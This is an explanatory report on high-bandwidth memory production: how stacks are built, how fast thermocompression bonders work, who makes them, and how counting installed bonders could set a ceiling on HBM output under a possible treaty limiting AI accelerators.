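# Thermocompression bonder counts as a measure of high-bandwidth memory output

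## High-bandwidth memory and the reason for bounding its output

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of thin DRAM chips, stacked right beside the processor they serve. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Chip companies buy HBM mainly for AI accelerators, the processor packages on which developers train and run AI models. Machines called thermocompression bonders place the chips on the stack and join them with heat and pressure. A few companies make most of these bonders, so inspectors could conceivably register and count them, then use the count to calculate the most HBM a state could produce in a year. Whether this would work depends on how manufacturers build the memory and who needs it.

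### What is in a stack

Manufacturers form memory circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cut the wafer into pieces called dies. An HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which connects the memory to the processor, and several DRAM dies above it. The industry counts only the DRAM dies when naming a stack, so a 12-high stack has thirteen dies. Power and signals travel up the stack through through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical electrical connections that pass through a die. The top die doesn't need them. The vias take up room, which lowers the amount of memory that fits in a given area. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's HBM3, against 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DDR4 dies.

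High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is named for the width of its connection to the processor. In HBM4, the newest generation, each stack has 2,048 data lines. Under the standard published in April 2025 by JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, each line can carry up to 8 gigabits a second, or about 2 terabytes a second for the stack. A circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, so the processor and memory sit together on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring, in an arrangement called 2.5D packaging. Memory makers stack chips vertically because space along the processor's edge is scarce. HBM can occupy only two of the four sides, and the other two carry the chip's remaining connections.

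JEDEC's standard provides for stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies, and a 16-die stack holds 64 gigabytes. At Hot Chips 2026, SK hynix described 12-high HBM4 as in production and 16-high as still under qualification, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). An HBM4 stack is 775 micrometres high, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer, because it has to be level with the processor next to it, so fitting in more dies means making each one thinner. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* puts them at roughly a twenty-fifth of the thickness of conventional DRAM. That figure comes from an equipment seller, but it gives an idea of how delicate the dies are to handle.

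### The order of manufacture

SK hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, has published the order of work. With testing added, it runs as follows.

1. A DRAM plant makes the memory wafers. Partway through, after the transistors and before the metal wiring, it etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make the TSVs.
2. The plant forms tiny solder bumps on the front of the wafer.
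3. It glues the wafer, front down, to a carrier wafer and grinds the back until the wafer is thin. Without the carrier the thinned wafer would warp.
4. It forms bumps on the back as well, then takes the carrier off.
5. It cuts the wafer into separate dies.
6. Here the bonder does its work. It sets the dies one on another on top of the base wafer, which at this point is still whole, with all its base dies side by side. Each die it sets is one placement, and a 12-high stack takes twelve. The base die needs no placement, being part of the wafer underneath.
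7. The plant covers the stacks with moulding material, grinds the moulded wafer to its final height and cuts it into individual stacks.
8. The manufacturer tests each stack before it goes into a package, because a bad one would waste an expensive interposer.
9. A packaging company mounts the good stacks beside the processor.

Samsung and Micron have the bonder complete every joint at step 6, whereas SK hynix forms the joints for a whole batch afterwards. This difference affects how fast a bonder can work.

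Very little of this sequence would catch the eye of a visitor to a DRAM plant. Applied Materials' *HBM* counts about 19 added steps on top of roughly 700 for conventional DRAM. The industry itself measures HBM capacity by TSV capacity, as Patel and colleagues explain, since TSV equipment is the main thing a plant must add to turn ordinary DRAM wafers into HBM wafers. Counting that equipment would be a rival to counting bonders. But it consists of etchers, deposition tools, plating tools and grinders, which do many other jobs in a chip plant, and it treats whole wafers at a time. The bonder handles the dies one by one, so the step from its work to a number of stacks is plain division. (Bonders have other uses too, and an inspector has to separate those out.)

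### Who makes HBM, and how much an accelerator takes

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export controls, puts their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%. The share of good stacks may differ somewhat, because the three companies lose different proportions to defects. Patel and colleagues rated Samsung's losses the worst in 2025.

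Chinese manufacturers are starting to make HBM. In early 2026 ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, was producing second-generation HBM and reportedly working on the third, which AI Frontiers places three to four years behind the leaders. A smaller effort serves Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Patel and colleagues report that XMC makes the wafers for this effort and SJSemi does the packaging. This split matters for inspections because the bonders may be in a different company's building from the DRAM line. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, expects two other Chinese memory makers, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

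Current accelerators carry eight or twelve stacks. NVIDIA gives its Rubin processor up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in 12-high stacks, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* puts the number of stacks at eight. AMD lists 432 gigabytes in twelve stacks for its MI455X. Both come to 36 gigabytes a stack, or twelve dies of 3 gigabytes, so one Rubin uses 96 placements and one MI455X uses 144. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight stacks, which came largely from Samsung and were mostly of an older 8-high type. That would make 64 placements. The AMD part therefore needs more than twice as many placements as the Huawei one, before allowing for dies that fail.

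### Why an inspector would look at the memory

Suppose states agree to limit how many AI accelerators each of them builds. Inspectors can visit declared factories, but detecting accelerators made in undeclared ones is harder. For that, inspectors want an input that accelerators can hardly do without and whose production they can bound from outside.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a fair candidate for bounding because manufacturers make it separately from the processor and join the two only at the packaging stage. According to AI Frontiers, this separation is why the United States could single out HBM in its December 2024 export controls. Proposals to track chipmaking machines apply the same idea to the equipment that makes the parts.

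AI accelerators depend on HBM because slow memory would leave their arithmetic units idle. To produce each token of an answer (a word or a piece of one), the accelerator reads all of the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that every leading accelerator for generative AI used HBM. Epoch AI judges that HBM supply, more than anything else, limits how many accelerators Huawei can build in 2026. It expects the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become a larger part of the problem by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows. That shift would not undermine a limit based on memory, because a state with spare processors would still need HBM stacks to go with them.

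One large exception is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has 128 gigabytes of memory that Epoch AI thinks is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. The evidence is indirect. A purported picture of the chip shows memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM, and Huawei had the chip in mass production in early 2026, when Chinese HBM was very scarce. Epoch AI does not rule out that CXMT designed a hybrid memory for Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported a plan for 750,000 units in 2026, and Epoch AI's median estimate for all Ascend chips that year is 1.5 million. On those figures, half of Huawei's accelerators that year would fall outside any limit on HBM.

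Huawei gives up bandwidth with the 950PR, which has 1.6 terabytes a second against 4 for the 950DT, a sister chip with the same processor die and HBM beside it. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage in which the model takes in the user's prompt, because lower bandwidth slows that stage least. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little traffic to memory, while writing the answer needs HBM. NVIDIA has announced a chip designed on the same principle, the Rubin CPX. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also published Patel and colleagues, describes it as having 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a graphics-card memory, and 20 petaflops of low-precision arithmetic, against 33.3 for the full Rubin processor with HBM.

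A limit on HBM bounds only the accelerators that use HBM, so an agreement that also covers prefill chips without HBM needs another way to count them. Such chips may become more common. Epoch AI finds no further non-HBM parts in Huawei's Ascend roadmap through 2029, but adds that roadmaps can change when memory is short enough, and a treaty limit on HBM would create such a shortage.

### Ceiling and estimate

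An estimate of HBM output is a best judgement of how much a producer made, preferably with a range. A ceiling is the most the producer could have made with its machines under the most favourable assumptions.

Epoch AI estimates the HBM shipped each quarter from accelerator sales. It draws many values for the number of accelerators sold from a probability distribution around its median figure, then multiplies them by the memory bandwidth of each type of chip. For one NVIDIA generation it also has to estimate the mix of H100s and H200s, because the sales data combine the two models and the H200 has 76% more memory. The method would miss a concealed accelerator because it starts with chips whose sale left some trace, though it is a sensible way to study a market.

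Generous assumptions alone do not make an estimate an upper bound. Epoch AI also ran an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, compared with 1.4 million in other estimates it cites. The higher figure is less likely to be exceeded, but it is still a judgement about how fast companies will expand, and no physical limit would stop them at 2 million.

An inspector can set an upper bound on the number of stacks a producer makes by counting every bonder and assuming that each one runs at its fastest rate every hour of the year and that every stack is good. The result is deliberately too high, because real plants stop for maintenance and lose stacks to defects. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, only about 92% of 8-high stacks survive, and fewer of the taller ones. Estimating actual output requires finding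 out or guessing this yield, but the inspector can ignore it when setting an upper bound, along with everything else a producer might misreport about how well its lines run.

An inspector needs the ceiling on output because the question under an agreement is whether a state could have hidden enough production to matter. If a state declares 1 million stacks a year and its bonders could have made at most 1.2 million, it can have hidden no more than 200,000, enough for 25,000 accelerators at eight stacks each. If its bonders could have made 5 million, the hidden stacks could supply half a million accelerators, and inspectors can rule out very little from the bonder count. An estimate of likely output then becomes useful, mostly for deciding which plants to visit. Eight is also a choice of divisor, since AMD's design takes twelve. A state that wanted to cheat would use as few stacks per accelerator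 as it could, so the safe divisor is the smallest number of stacks with which an accelerator is still worth building.

Even a sound ceiling covers only the stacks that the counted machines could make during the count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American controls took effect; AI Frontiers' figures add up to 13 million. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. A bonder count that began in January 2025 would not have included the stockpile, so inspectors would have had to add it to the ceiling separately.

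## What a thermocompression bonder does and how fast it works

To estimate how many stacks a given number of bonders can produce, an inspector has to know how many dies each machine can place in an hour. That depends mostly on how long the machine takes to heat solder and let it cool. Kulicke & Soffa, an equipment maker that developed bonders for stacked memory in the mid-2010s, published unusually detailed accounts of the process. Its figures are a decade old and come from a company with an interest in selling its machines, but they show which steps take the most time, and current machines still have to melt solder and let it solidify.

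### One placement, step by step

The dies reach the machine as a cut wafer on sticky tape. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding* (Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues, 2014) divides the work on each die into phases. For a die with a film of adhesive on its underside, the phases are roughly as follows.

1. A pick tool lifts the die off the tape, turns it over and hands it to the bond head, the heated arm that does the rest. The film touches the pick tool during the handover and would melt onto it if the head were hot, so the head has to be at about 80°C.
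2. The head carries the die over to the stack. Cameras look up at the die and down at the stack, and the machine lines the two up. The head stays below about 150°C here so that the film does not turn runny.
3. The head comes down quickly, then slowly for the last stretch, so that the film can spread without trapping air.
4. The head presses the die down and heats it to around 280°C. The film flows and sets while the solder bumps melt onto the pads below.
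5. The solder cools and freezes, the head lets go, and it returns for the next die. Once the film has set it holds the die in place, so the head can lift off early and do much of its cooling on the way back.

The force varies a great deal with the process. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016) gives Kulicke & Soffa's specification for the end of 2016 for a model that places dies on package substrates. It lists forces from 0.5 to 500 newtons, placement accurate to 1.5 micrometres and dies as thin as 30 micrometres. The company sold a sister model for placing dies on wafers, which is the kind HBM needs. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* (Eitan, March 2026) lists forces from 0.1 to 300 newtons and temperatures up to 400°C for the current Firebird machine from the equipment maker ASMPT. On an HBM die, 300 newtons would be about the weight of a 30-kilogram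 load on roughly one square centimetre.

The head has to line up connections that are about 40 micrometres apart, according to Patel and colleagues, so an error of 2 micrometres is a twentieth of the spacing. ASMPT's target for 16-high stacks is an error of 0.8 micrometres.

### Where the time goes

Colosimo and colleagues worked out how fast such a machine could ever go. Their bond head heated at 200°C a second and cooled at 100°C a second. A swing from 180°C to 260°C and back therefore takes at least 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 seconds. Very fast movements add about another 1.2 seconds, so each head sets a die every 2.4 seconds. For the whole machine,

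placements per hour = 3,600 × number of heads ÷ seconds per placement,

which comes to 3,000 for a bonder with two heads. The limit is in fact slightly higher, because a head can do some of its cooling while it moves.

Film bonding falls well short of this because the head has to start each cycle at 80°C, a hundred degrees lower than in the calculation. In a breakdown of one film cycle that Kulicke & Soffa made in 2016, heating took 40% of the time and cooling took 31%. The remaining 29% went to handing over the die, moving, aligning and shifting the substrate, with alignment alone taking 5%.

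Cooling the head is harder to speed up than heating it. By 2016 Kulicke & Soffa's heads could heat at up to 350°C a second, but air cooled them at only about 125 to 130°C a second, and more slowly as they approached room temperature, so the last few dozen degrees down to 80°C were the slowest. The company then found a way to hand over film-covered dies at 150°C without damaging the film. With two heads, this raised the rate from 1,236 placements an hour to 1,726, which cut the time each head took per die from 5.8 seconds to 4.2.

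One change in how the film was handled raised the same process's output by 40%. A bonder's hourly output means little unless it is reported with the process and, ideally, the temperatures.

### Film bonding and batch reflow

Samsung and Micron use the process described above, which the industry calls TC-NCF, for thermocompression with non-conductive film. Eitan says the method controls warping and the gap between dies well, since the head holds each die flat while the joints form. Its drawbacks are low throughput, high cost and a film that conducts heat poorly.

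Pressure also limits how many bumps a die can have. The head has to squeeze the film out from between the bumps and the pads. SK hynix engineers Lee, Park and colleagues explain in *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (2023) that more bumps need more force, and too much force cracks the die. Extra bumps are useful even where they carry no signal, because they conduct heat out of the stack.

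SK hynix used film up to its second generation of HBM and has used MR-MUF (mass reflow and moulded underfill) since 2019. Lee and colleagues describe the steps for an 8-high stack. The machine dips each die in flux, a liquid that strips oxide off the solder, and sets it on the stack without pressing. When all the stacks on the wafer are complete, an oven melts every joint at once. The plant then forces a liquid moulding compound into the gaps, which are 15 micrometres high. In the engineers' comparison, memory dies in the MR-MUF stack ran 14°C cooler than those in a film stack doing the same work.

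With this method, the head doesn't hold the die in the oven, so if the die warps, some of its bumps never touch the pads. Lee and colleagues found that the joints formed reliably only when the dies were warped by no more than 20 micrometres in either direction. They raised this limit to 30 micrometres by placing one level of dies across the whole wafer before starting the next, instead of completing each stack in turn. Neighbouring dies on a DRAM wafer tend to warp alike, and the new order kept them from ending up in the same stack.

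With MR-MUF, the bonder spends less time on each die because it does not wait for film to flow and set, and the long heating and cooling happen in separate ovens. Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, a general survey of the equipment, describes these ovens as cheap and able to keep up with many placement machines. Patel and colleagues call MR-MUF far more productive than film bonding but do not quantify the difference.

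### What SK hynix does with its bonders

SK hynix, the largest HBM producer, still appears to depend on thermocompression bonders. Patel and colleagues also wrote that it had managed to "sidestep" thermocompression bonding because it had other ways of controlling warpage, which, taken literally, would exclude it from any count of bonders. But in the same article they described how much SK hynix relied on Hanmi Semiconductor, the South Korean company that sells most HBM bonders. Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants in April 2025 in a dispute over a rival's order, and Patel and colleagues judged that within months, possibly weeks, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products without the engineers. SK hynix has also kept buying bonders. According to Yonhap's *SK하이닉스, 한미반도체 TC본더 442억원 발주* (June 2026), it ordered about fifteen more for HBM4, a product for which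 the news agency calls bonders essential.

The two claims are consistent because one is about the process and the other is about the machine. SK hynix avoids thermocompression as a way of finishing joints, but it still uses thermocompression bonders to place the dies and, in its taller stacks, to tack them down. By SK hynix's own account, when it moved to 12-high HBM3 in 2023, the dies had to be 40% thinner than in the 8-high version, and they warped. It responded by applying a momentary burst of high heat to each die as it went onto the stack. The burst fuses the bumps under the new die to thin pads on the die below, which holds the new die flat until the oven melts all the joints properly. SK hynix calls the combined process Advanced MR-MUF.

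The company does not name the machine that delivers the burst. It is very probably the bonder, since the job requires placement within a couple of micrometres and a head that heats and cools in moments. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a Korean press report that Hanmi's bonders can be used for both the film process and MR-MUF. Another hint is that DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's catalogue page, lists some Hanmi models with equipment for film and paste, and others with low bonding force and four heads, which would suit a process that only tacks chips in place.

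It is less clear whether the 8-high process of Lee and colleagues needed a thermocompression bonder, because it used neither pressure nor a burst of heat. An ordinary flip-chip placement machine, which mounts dies face down on their solder bumps, might have been enough. But Patel wrote in 2022 that all three memory makers had to use thermocompression for stacks of eight or more dies because the dies were so thin. Hanmi was also SK hynix's only supplier of bonders until late 2024. SK hynix therefore seems to have used bonders throughout, but its engineers' description leaves open the possibility of building shorter stacks without them.

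Both processes need one placement per die, whether the head finishes the joint or only tacks it, so an inspector can still divide placements by dies per stack to count stacks. But batch reflow is faster, so a state that uses film today could switch and make more stacks with the same machines. Although the switch would be difficult, partly because SK hynix's moulding material is proprietary, a ceiling on output has to allow for it. The ceiling must therefore use the faster process's rate for every machine capable of it, whichever process the plant declares.

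### Published rates

The table gathers figures that name their process, or at least their year.

| Year | Machine and process | Placements an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bonders then on the market, two heads | 300–400 | Colosimo and colleagues |
| 2014 | Kulicke & Soffa's new bonder, maker's claim for real processes | 1,000–2,000 | Colosimo and colleagues |
| 2016 | Film, die handed over at 80°C, two heads | 1,236 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
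| 2016 | Film, die handed over at 150°C, two heads | 1,726 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| 2016 | Full bond, bumps dipped in flux | about 1,000 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| 2016 | Full bond, flux printed on the substrate | over 1,500 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
| 2016 | "Sprint" rate, specification for year end, two heads | 3,500 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* |
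| 2022 | Advanced bonders in general, about $1.25 million each | 500–1,000 | Patel |

Patel's range is the only one from an outside analyst, and it is lower than the figures Kulicke & Soffa gave six years earlier. He warns that the numbers vary widely with the accuracy a customer wants. Kulicke & Soffa's figures come from demonstrations under conditions it chose, and a production line stacking very thin dies twelve high could well run slower.

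None of these rows describes a current HBM machine, and the makers' publicity for current machines gives no hourly rate. Hanmi claimed significantly improved productivity when it launched its HBM4 bonder, but Evertiq's report, *HANMI Semiconductor launches TC BONDER 4 for HBM4* (2025), gives no number. The distributor's page lists "quadruple" productivity for the four-head models without a baseline. Eitan calls Firebird's processes high-throughput but gives no figure.

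An analyst estimating a film line's real output might therefore start from roughly 500 to 1,200 placements an hour for a two-head machine, though this range is a guess. A ceiling needs a higher figure. The sprint rate of 3,500 an hour is a reasonable marker for a machine that does little more than place dies, because it leaves each head about two seconds per die, too short for a film cycle. Four heads working at the same speed without getting in each other's way would place 7,000 an hour. That is several times any rate in the table for a finished joint, so a ceiling based on it would be very loose.

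Better figures exist but are private. Kulicke & Soffa's engineers used machine logs to compare the actual time of each step with the predicted time, so the data needed to calculate a real rate existed in 2016 and presumably still do. A manufacturer also knows the rate it promised the customer.

### What makes a bonder faster or slower

The simplest way to raise a bonder's output is to add heads, since each head runs its own cycle. A hundred four-head bonders may do as much work as two hundred two-head ones, so the register should record bond heads as well as machines.

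Narrowing the head's temperature swing shortens the bonding cycle more than faster heaters do. Kulicke & Soffa raised its heating specification from 200°C to 350°C a second between 2015 and 2016, but raised its cooling specification only from 100°C to 150°C a second. In the company's work with flux, a head that dipped each die had to cool to about 80°C first, and the dip added half a second, so the cycle took 6.9 seconds. Printing the flux on the substrate instead removed the dip and cut the swing from more than 200°C to about 120°C, and the cycle fell to 4.8 seconds.

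A bonder could also finish several layers together. The head would tack a few film-covered dies in quick succession, then press and heat them as a group in one slow cycle. Kulicke & Soffa's figures all assume a heating cycle for every die, so a producer that mastered group bonding would beat those figures. But because the head heats from above, the lowest joint in the group melts last, and the top die has to stay at high temperature until it does. MR-MUF already avoids this problem by heating the whole wafer in an oven.

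Thin dies slow bonding because they curl and crack easily. The head must press gently and, in a film process, hold the die until something else can hold it in place. Thin dies do heat quickly. In tests by Colosimo and colleagues, even a die 125 micrometres thick, several times the thickness of those in current stacks, lagged the heater by less than a fifth of a second.

In a tall stack, heat from each new joint travels down and can remelt the joints beneath it. When Colosimo and colleagues stacked four thin dies without any filler between them, heating at close to 200°C a second produced sound joints in every layer. At about 100°C a second, some of the lower joints remelted whenever the top layer bonded well. Film protects against this to some extent because it has already set around the older joints. Small tilts also add up, and Patel and colleagues note that a slight lack of flatness that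 is harmless over a few layers can ruin a tall stack.

Finer bumps need more careful alignment, but alignment took only 5% of Kulicke & Soffa's film cycle, so doubling that time would reduce output by about 5%. Uneven heating reduces output more, because if some bumps reach melting point later than others, the head has to stay at the top temperature until the last ones melt. One extra second of waiting would cut the table's 1,236 placements an hour to about 1,050.

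Some bonders cannot make a given product. Patel and colleagues report that a batch of ASMPT bonders SK hynix ordered in 2024 did not work for its 12-high HBM3E. An upper limit on output should still count these machines at the full rate, because a producer might get them working or use them for shorter stacks.

### Current machines

Hanmi introduces new model names quickly. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches Dual TC Bonder for HBM* covered the second-generation Dragon in August 2023. The third-generation Griffin followed a month later, and the Tiger in April 2024. By then, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Dual TC Bonder Tiger'*, Hanmi was selling the Griffin as its "hyper" model and the Dragon as its "premium" one, to suit each customer's specification. Two machines with the same model name may therefore have different options, and an inspector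 would need the configuration from the maker's records.

Hanmi launched the TC Bonder 4 for HBM4 in May 2025. There is a market for it partly because JEDEC decided to allow stacks 775 micrometres tall. Some in the industry had expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps, but the extra height left room for solder. In June 2026, SK hynix ordered an upgraded version, the TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin, which Yonhap says was reportedly tuned to SK hynix's needs.

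Hanmi's next model is the Wide TC Bonder, for HBM5 and HBM6. It is designed for larger dies, which have room for more TSVs and bumps, so a stack gains capacity and bandwidth without growing taller (권, 2026, *한미반도체, '2026 세미콘 코리아'서 와이드 TC 본더 첫 공개*). In February 2026 Hanmi planned to release the machine later that year. By October the date had moved to 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*).

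Buyers of the Wide TC Bonder will be able to add fluxless bonding, which is also ASMPT's main focus. Solder does not join well through a layer of oxide. Flux removes the oxide but leaves residue in the gaps, which become harder to clean as they shrink. Some fluxless machines use formic acid vapour, which according to Eitan can leave salt crystals behind. ASMPT instead cleans the die and the wafer with a plasma inside the bonder, and the only by-product is water vapour. The head then makes the joint by thermocompression, and moulding compound fills the gaps afterwards. Eitan reports a working 16-high sample, 775 micrometres tall, made with a large HBM supplier he does not name, but a sample is little evidence of yield or speed in production.

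If SK hynix adopted fluxless bonding, its bonders would go back to finishing every joint, and each would probably place fewer dies an hour than it does now. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that SK hynix had evaluated fluxless bonding early, as a step towards hybrid bonding, and that the company expects to need new methods beyond 20 layers. Observers linked its purchase of seven ASMPT bonders in November 2025 to that research.

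How long HBM makers keep using solder may again depend on JEDEC. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026) reported that JEDEC was considering raising the permitted HBM height from 775 to about 900 micrometres. The change could delay hybrid bonding in mass production by five years, and the industry expects thermocompression bonders to remain the main HBM bonding machines for much of that time.

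## Counting the bonders already sold

Nobody publishes a list of the world's thermocompression bonders, so an analyst has to estimate the installed base (all bonders delivered and still usable) from the makers' contracts, revenue and factory sizes. Most of the figures come from Korean newspapers, which often rely on unnamed people in the industry, so the estimate can only be a range.

### The makers and their customers

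Hanmi Semiconductor, based in Incheon, earns more from HBM bonders than all its competitors together. It launched a dual bonder for stacked memory in 2017 and for years was SK hynix's only bonder supplier. Micron became its second large customer in 2024, and Chinese memory makers also buy from it.

SEMES, a Samsung Electronics subsidiary, sells its bonders to its parent. Its HBM bonder went into mass production in 2022 and suits Samsung's film process, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semes' TC Bonder for HBM Wins Prestigious IR52 Jang Young Sil Award*. Until about 2024, SEMES supplied Samsung with fewer bonders than the Japanese makers Toray and Shinkawa did. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea (2026) described SEMES as the main supplier. By then Samsung had also agreed to try an ASMPT bonder on a production line, but had not committed to buying any.

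Hanwha Semitech, which older reports call Hanwha Precision Machinery, entered the business in March 2025 with two SK hynix contracts. TrendForce reported that the contracts covered 12 machines for 42 billion won, or 3.5 billion won each. By May, SK hynix's orders from Hanwha had reached 80.5 billion won, more than the 55.2 billion won it ordered from Hanmi that year (박, in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스에 96억원 규모 TC 본더 공급*). But TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) cites a report in the trade publication The Elec that SK hynix was not using Hanwha's machines for HBM4 in December 2025.

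ASMPT, of Singapore, claims the largest installed base of thermocompression bonders in the world, with more than 500 machines. Many of them are used for products other than HBM. In July 2026 ASMPT (2026) announced orders for more than 50 machines that mount AI processors on substrates, and a month earlier it sold eight to a maker of CPUs. Its main HBM customer is SK hynix, which ordered dozens of machines for 12-high HBM3E in October 2024 and seven more for HBM4 a year later.

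Reports disagree about the 2024 batch. Patel and colleagues reported that the machines did not work for that product, while The Elec wrote that SK hynix had credited them with helping it reach mass production. The Elec also reported that ASMPT had supplied about half the bonders SK hynix was using for HBM4 in December 2025. So at least some of ASMPT's machines are in service, and a count has to include them all.

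Market researchers list Shinkawa under the name of its parent, Yamaha Robotics. It supplied Samsung and Micron, and Micron added Hanmi as a supplier because Shinkawa was busy with its largest customer (Noh 2024, *ASMPT supplies demo TC bonder to Micron*). Besi, in the Netherlands, also makes thermocompression bonders but has bet on hybrid bonding. Its orders for hybrid machines in the first nine months of 2026 were more than double those for all of 2025 (Vifflin 2026, *Besi's quarterly orders beat expectations as AI data centre demand stays strong*). Toray, Besi and Kulicke & Soffa were not among the four largest sellers of HBM bonders in 2025.

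### Why Hanmi's share is 90% in one place and 71.2% in another

In April 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* cited a Chosun Daily newspaper report that Hanmi had a 90% share of bonders for HBM3E, a single generation of high-bandwidth memory. SK hynix and Micron were making HBM3E largely on Hanmi machines, while Samsung was redesigning its own version to reduce losses from defects.

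The research firm TechInsights put Hanmi's share of revenue from HBM bonders at 71.2% for January to September 2025. Hanmi publicised the figure that December, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) reported. The total covers every generation of HBM, so it includes the machines SEMES sells to Samsung. SEMES came second with 13.1%, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6% each.

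Newspapers sometimes drop the word "HBM" when they repeat the 71.2%, which makes it look like Hanmi's share of all thermocompression bonders. That can't be right if ASMPT's target of 35 to 40% of the whole market is realistic, because only 28.8% would be left for other suppliers.

The smaller shares are somewhat doubtful. The four named companies' shares add up to 95.5%, leaving about $16 million, or 23 billion won, for everyone else. But Hanwha had signed contracts worth 80.5 billion won by May, and 경향신문's *한화세미텍 ‘2세대 하이브리드 본더’ 베일 벗었다…“차세대 반도체 시장 선점 나선다* put its 2025 bonder sales at more than 90 billion won. Hanwha may have booked most of that revenue in the last quarter, or TechInsights may have missed some of it. Hanmi, which chose to publish the ranking, was suing Hanwha over patents at the time.

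The installed base includes bonders Samsung bought from Toray and Shinkawa years earlier, so none of these percentages is a share of the machines now in factories.

### Counting from orders

Hanmi's contracts with SK hynix are the best-documented part of the count. In June 2026 Hanmi disclosed a 44.2 billion won contract for HBM4 bonders. The filing gave no quantity, but industry watchers estimated 14 or 15 machines, based on a price of roughly 3 billion won each (Hong 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*). A 42.8 billion won contract from May 2025 also works out at about 15.

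Earlier machines probably cost less. Hanmi reportedly raised its prices to SK hynix by 25 to 28% in spring 2025 (Wang, 2025, *The TC Bonder Drama*). If the 3 billion won price includes that increase, the previous price was about 2.4 billion. The table applies both prices to the contracts reported in the press.

| Hanmi's contracts with SK hynix | Billion won | Assumed price, billion won | Machines |
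|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 101.2 | 2.4 | 42 |
| February 2024 | 86 | 2.4 | 36 |
| March 2024 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9 |
| By June 2024 | about 150 | 2.4 | 62 |
| All of 2025 | 55.2 | 3 | 18 |
| January 2026 | 9.65 | 3 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 44.2 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | about 468 | | about 185 |

The first three sums come from The Asia Business Daily. The fourth comes from TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea’s TC Bonder* (2024), which gives it as about $108 million. At 3 billion won per machine in every order, the same money would have bought only 156 machines.

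Hanmi says it has sold SK hynix about 600 billion won of bonders and other items over ten years (박 (2026), in *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도*), and the contracts in the table make up nearly four-fifths of that. The other 130 billion won or so presumably covers machines from before mid-2023, contracts the press didn't report, and equipment other than bonders. Most of SK hynix's Hanmi machines are therefore at most about three years old, and few are likely to have been scrapped.

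The evidence for Micron is thinner. The Elec reported an order for around 50 Hanmi bonders in spring 2025 and expected another 20 to 30 in the second half of the year, after "dozens" in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders"... Korean Memory HBM Leadership Under Threat* (2025) reports that overseas customers accounted for as much as 90% of Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025. Total sales that quarter were about 148 billion won, working back from the fall Hong reports for the following year. If overseas customers had bought only bonders, at 3 billion won each, their spending would have paid for about 44 machines, so an order of 50 over several months is believable.

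Orders predicted in the press are a poor basis for a count. In December 2025, The Elec expected SK hynix to order roughly 100 bonders the following March. Hanmi's two known contracts with SK hynix in the first half of 2026 total about 18 bonders. Hanwha also won two contracts early that year, but their size is unclear, so SK hynix may have ordered the other roughly 80 from several makers or may not have ordered them.

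### Dividing revenue by price

Revenue covers customers whose orders never became public. TechInsights put Hanmi's revenue from HBM bonders at $247.7 million for the first nine months of 2025. At the exchange rate of that December, 3 billion won was about $2 million, so

machines sold = revenue ÷ average price = 247.7 ÷ 2 ≈ 124.

Since Hanmi had 71.2% of the market, the whole market was worth about $348 million, or some 170 machines, a rate of about 230 a year.

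The estimate depends heavily on the average price, and prices differ by maker and by customer. Hanwha charged SK hynix about 3.5 billion won a machine, and ASMPT charged it about 4 billion. Micron's film process needs more elaborate equipment, which The Elec gave as a possible reason for the higher prices. If Hanmi's average had been 4 billion won, it would have sold 92 machines in those nine months. At its older price of 2.4 billion, it would have sold 153. An inspector who wants an upper limit on the count has to use the lowest plausible price.

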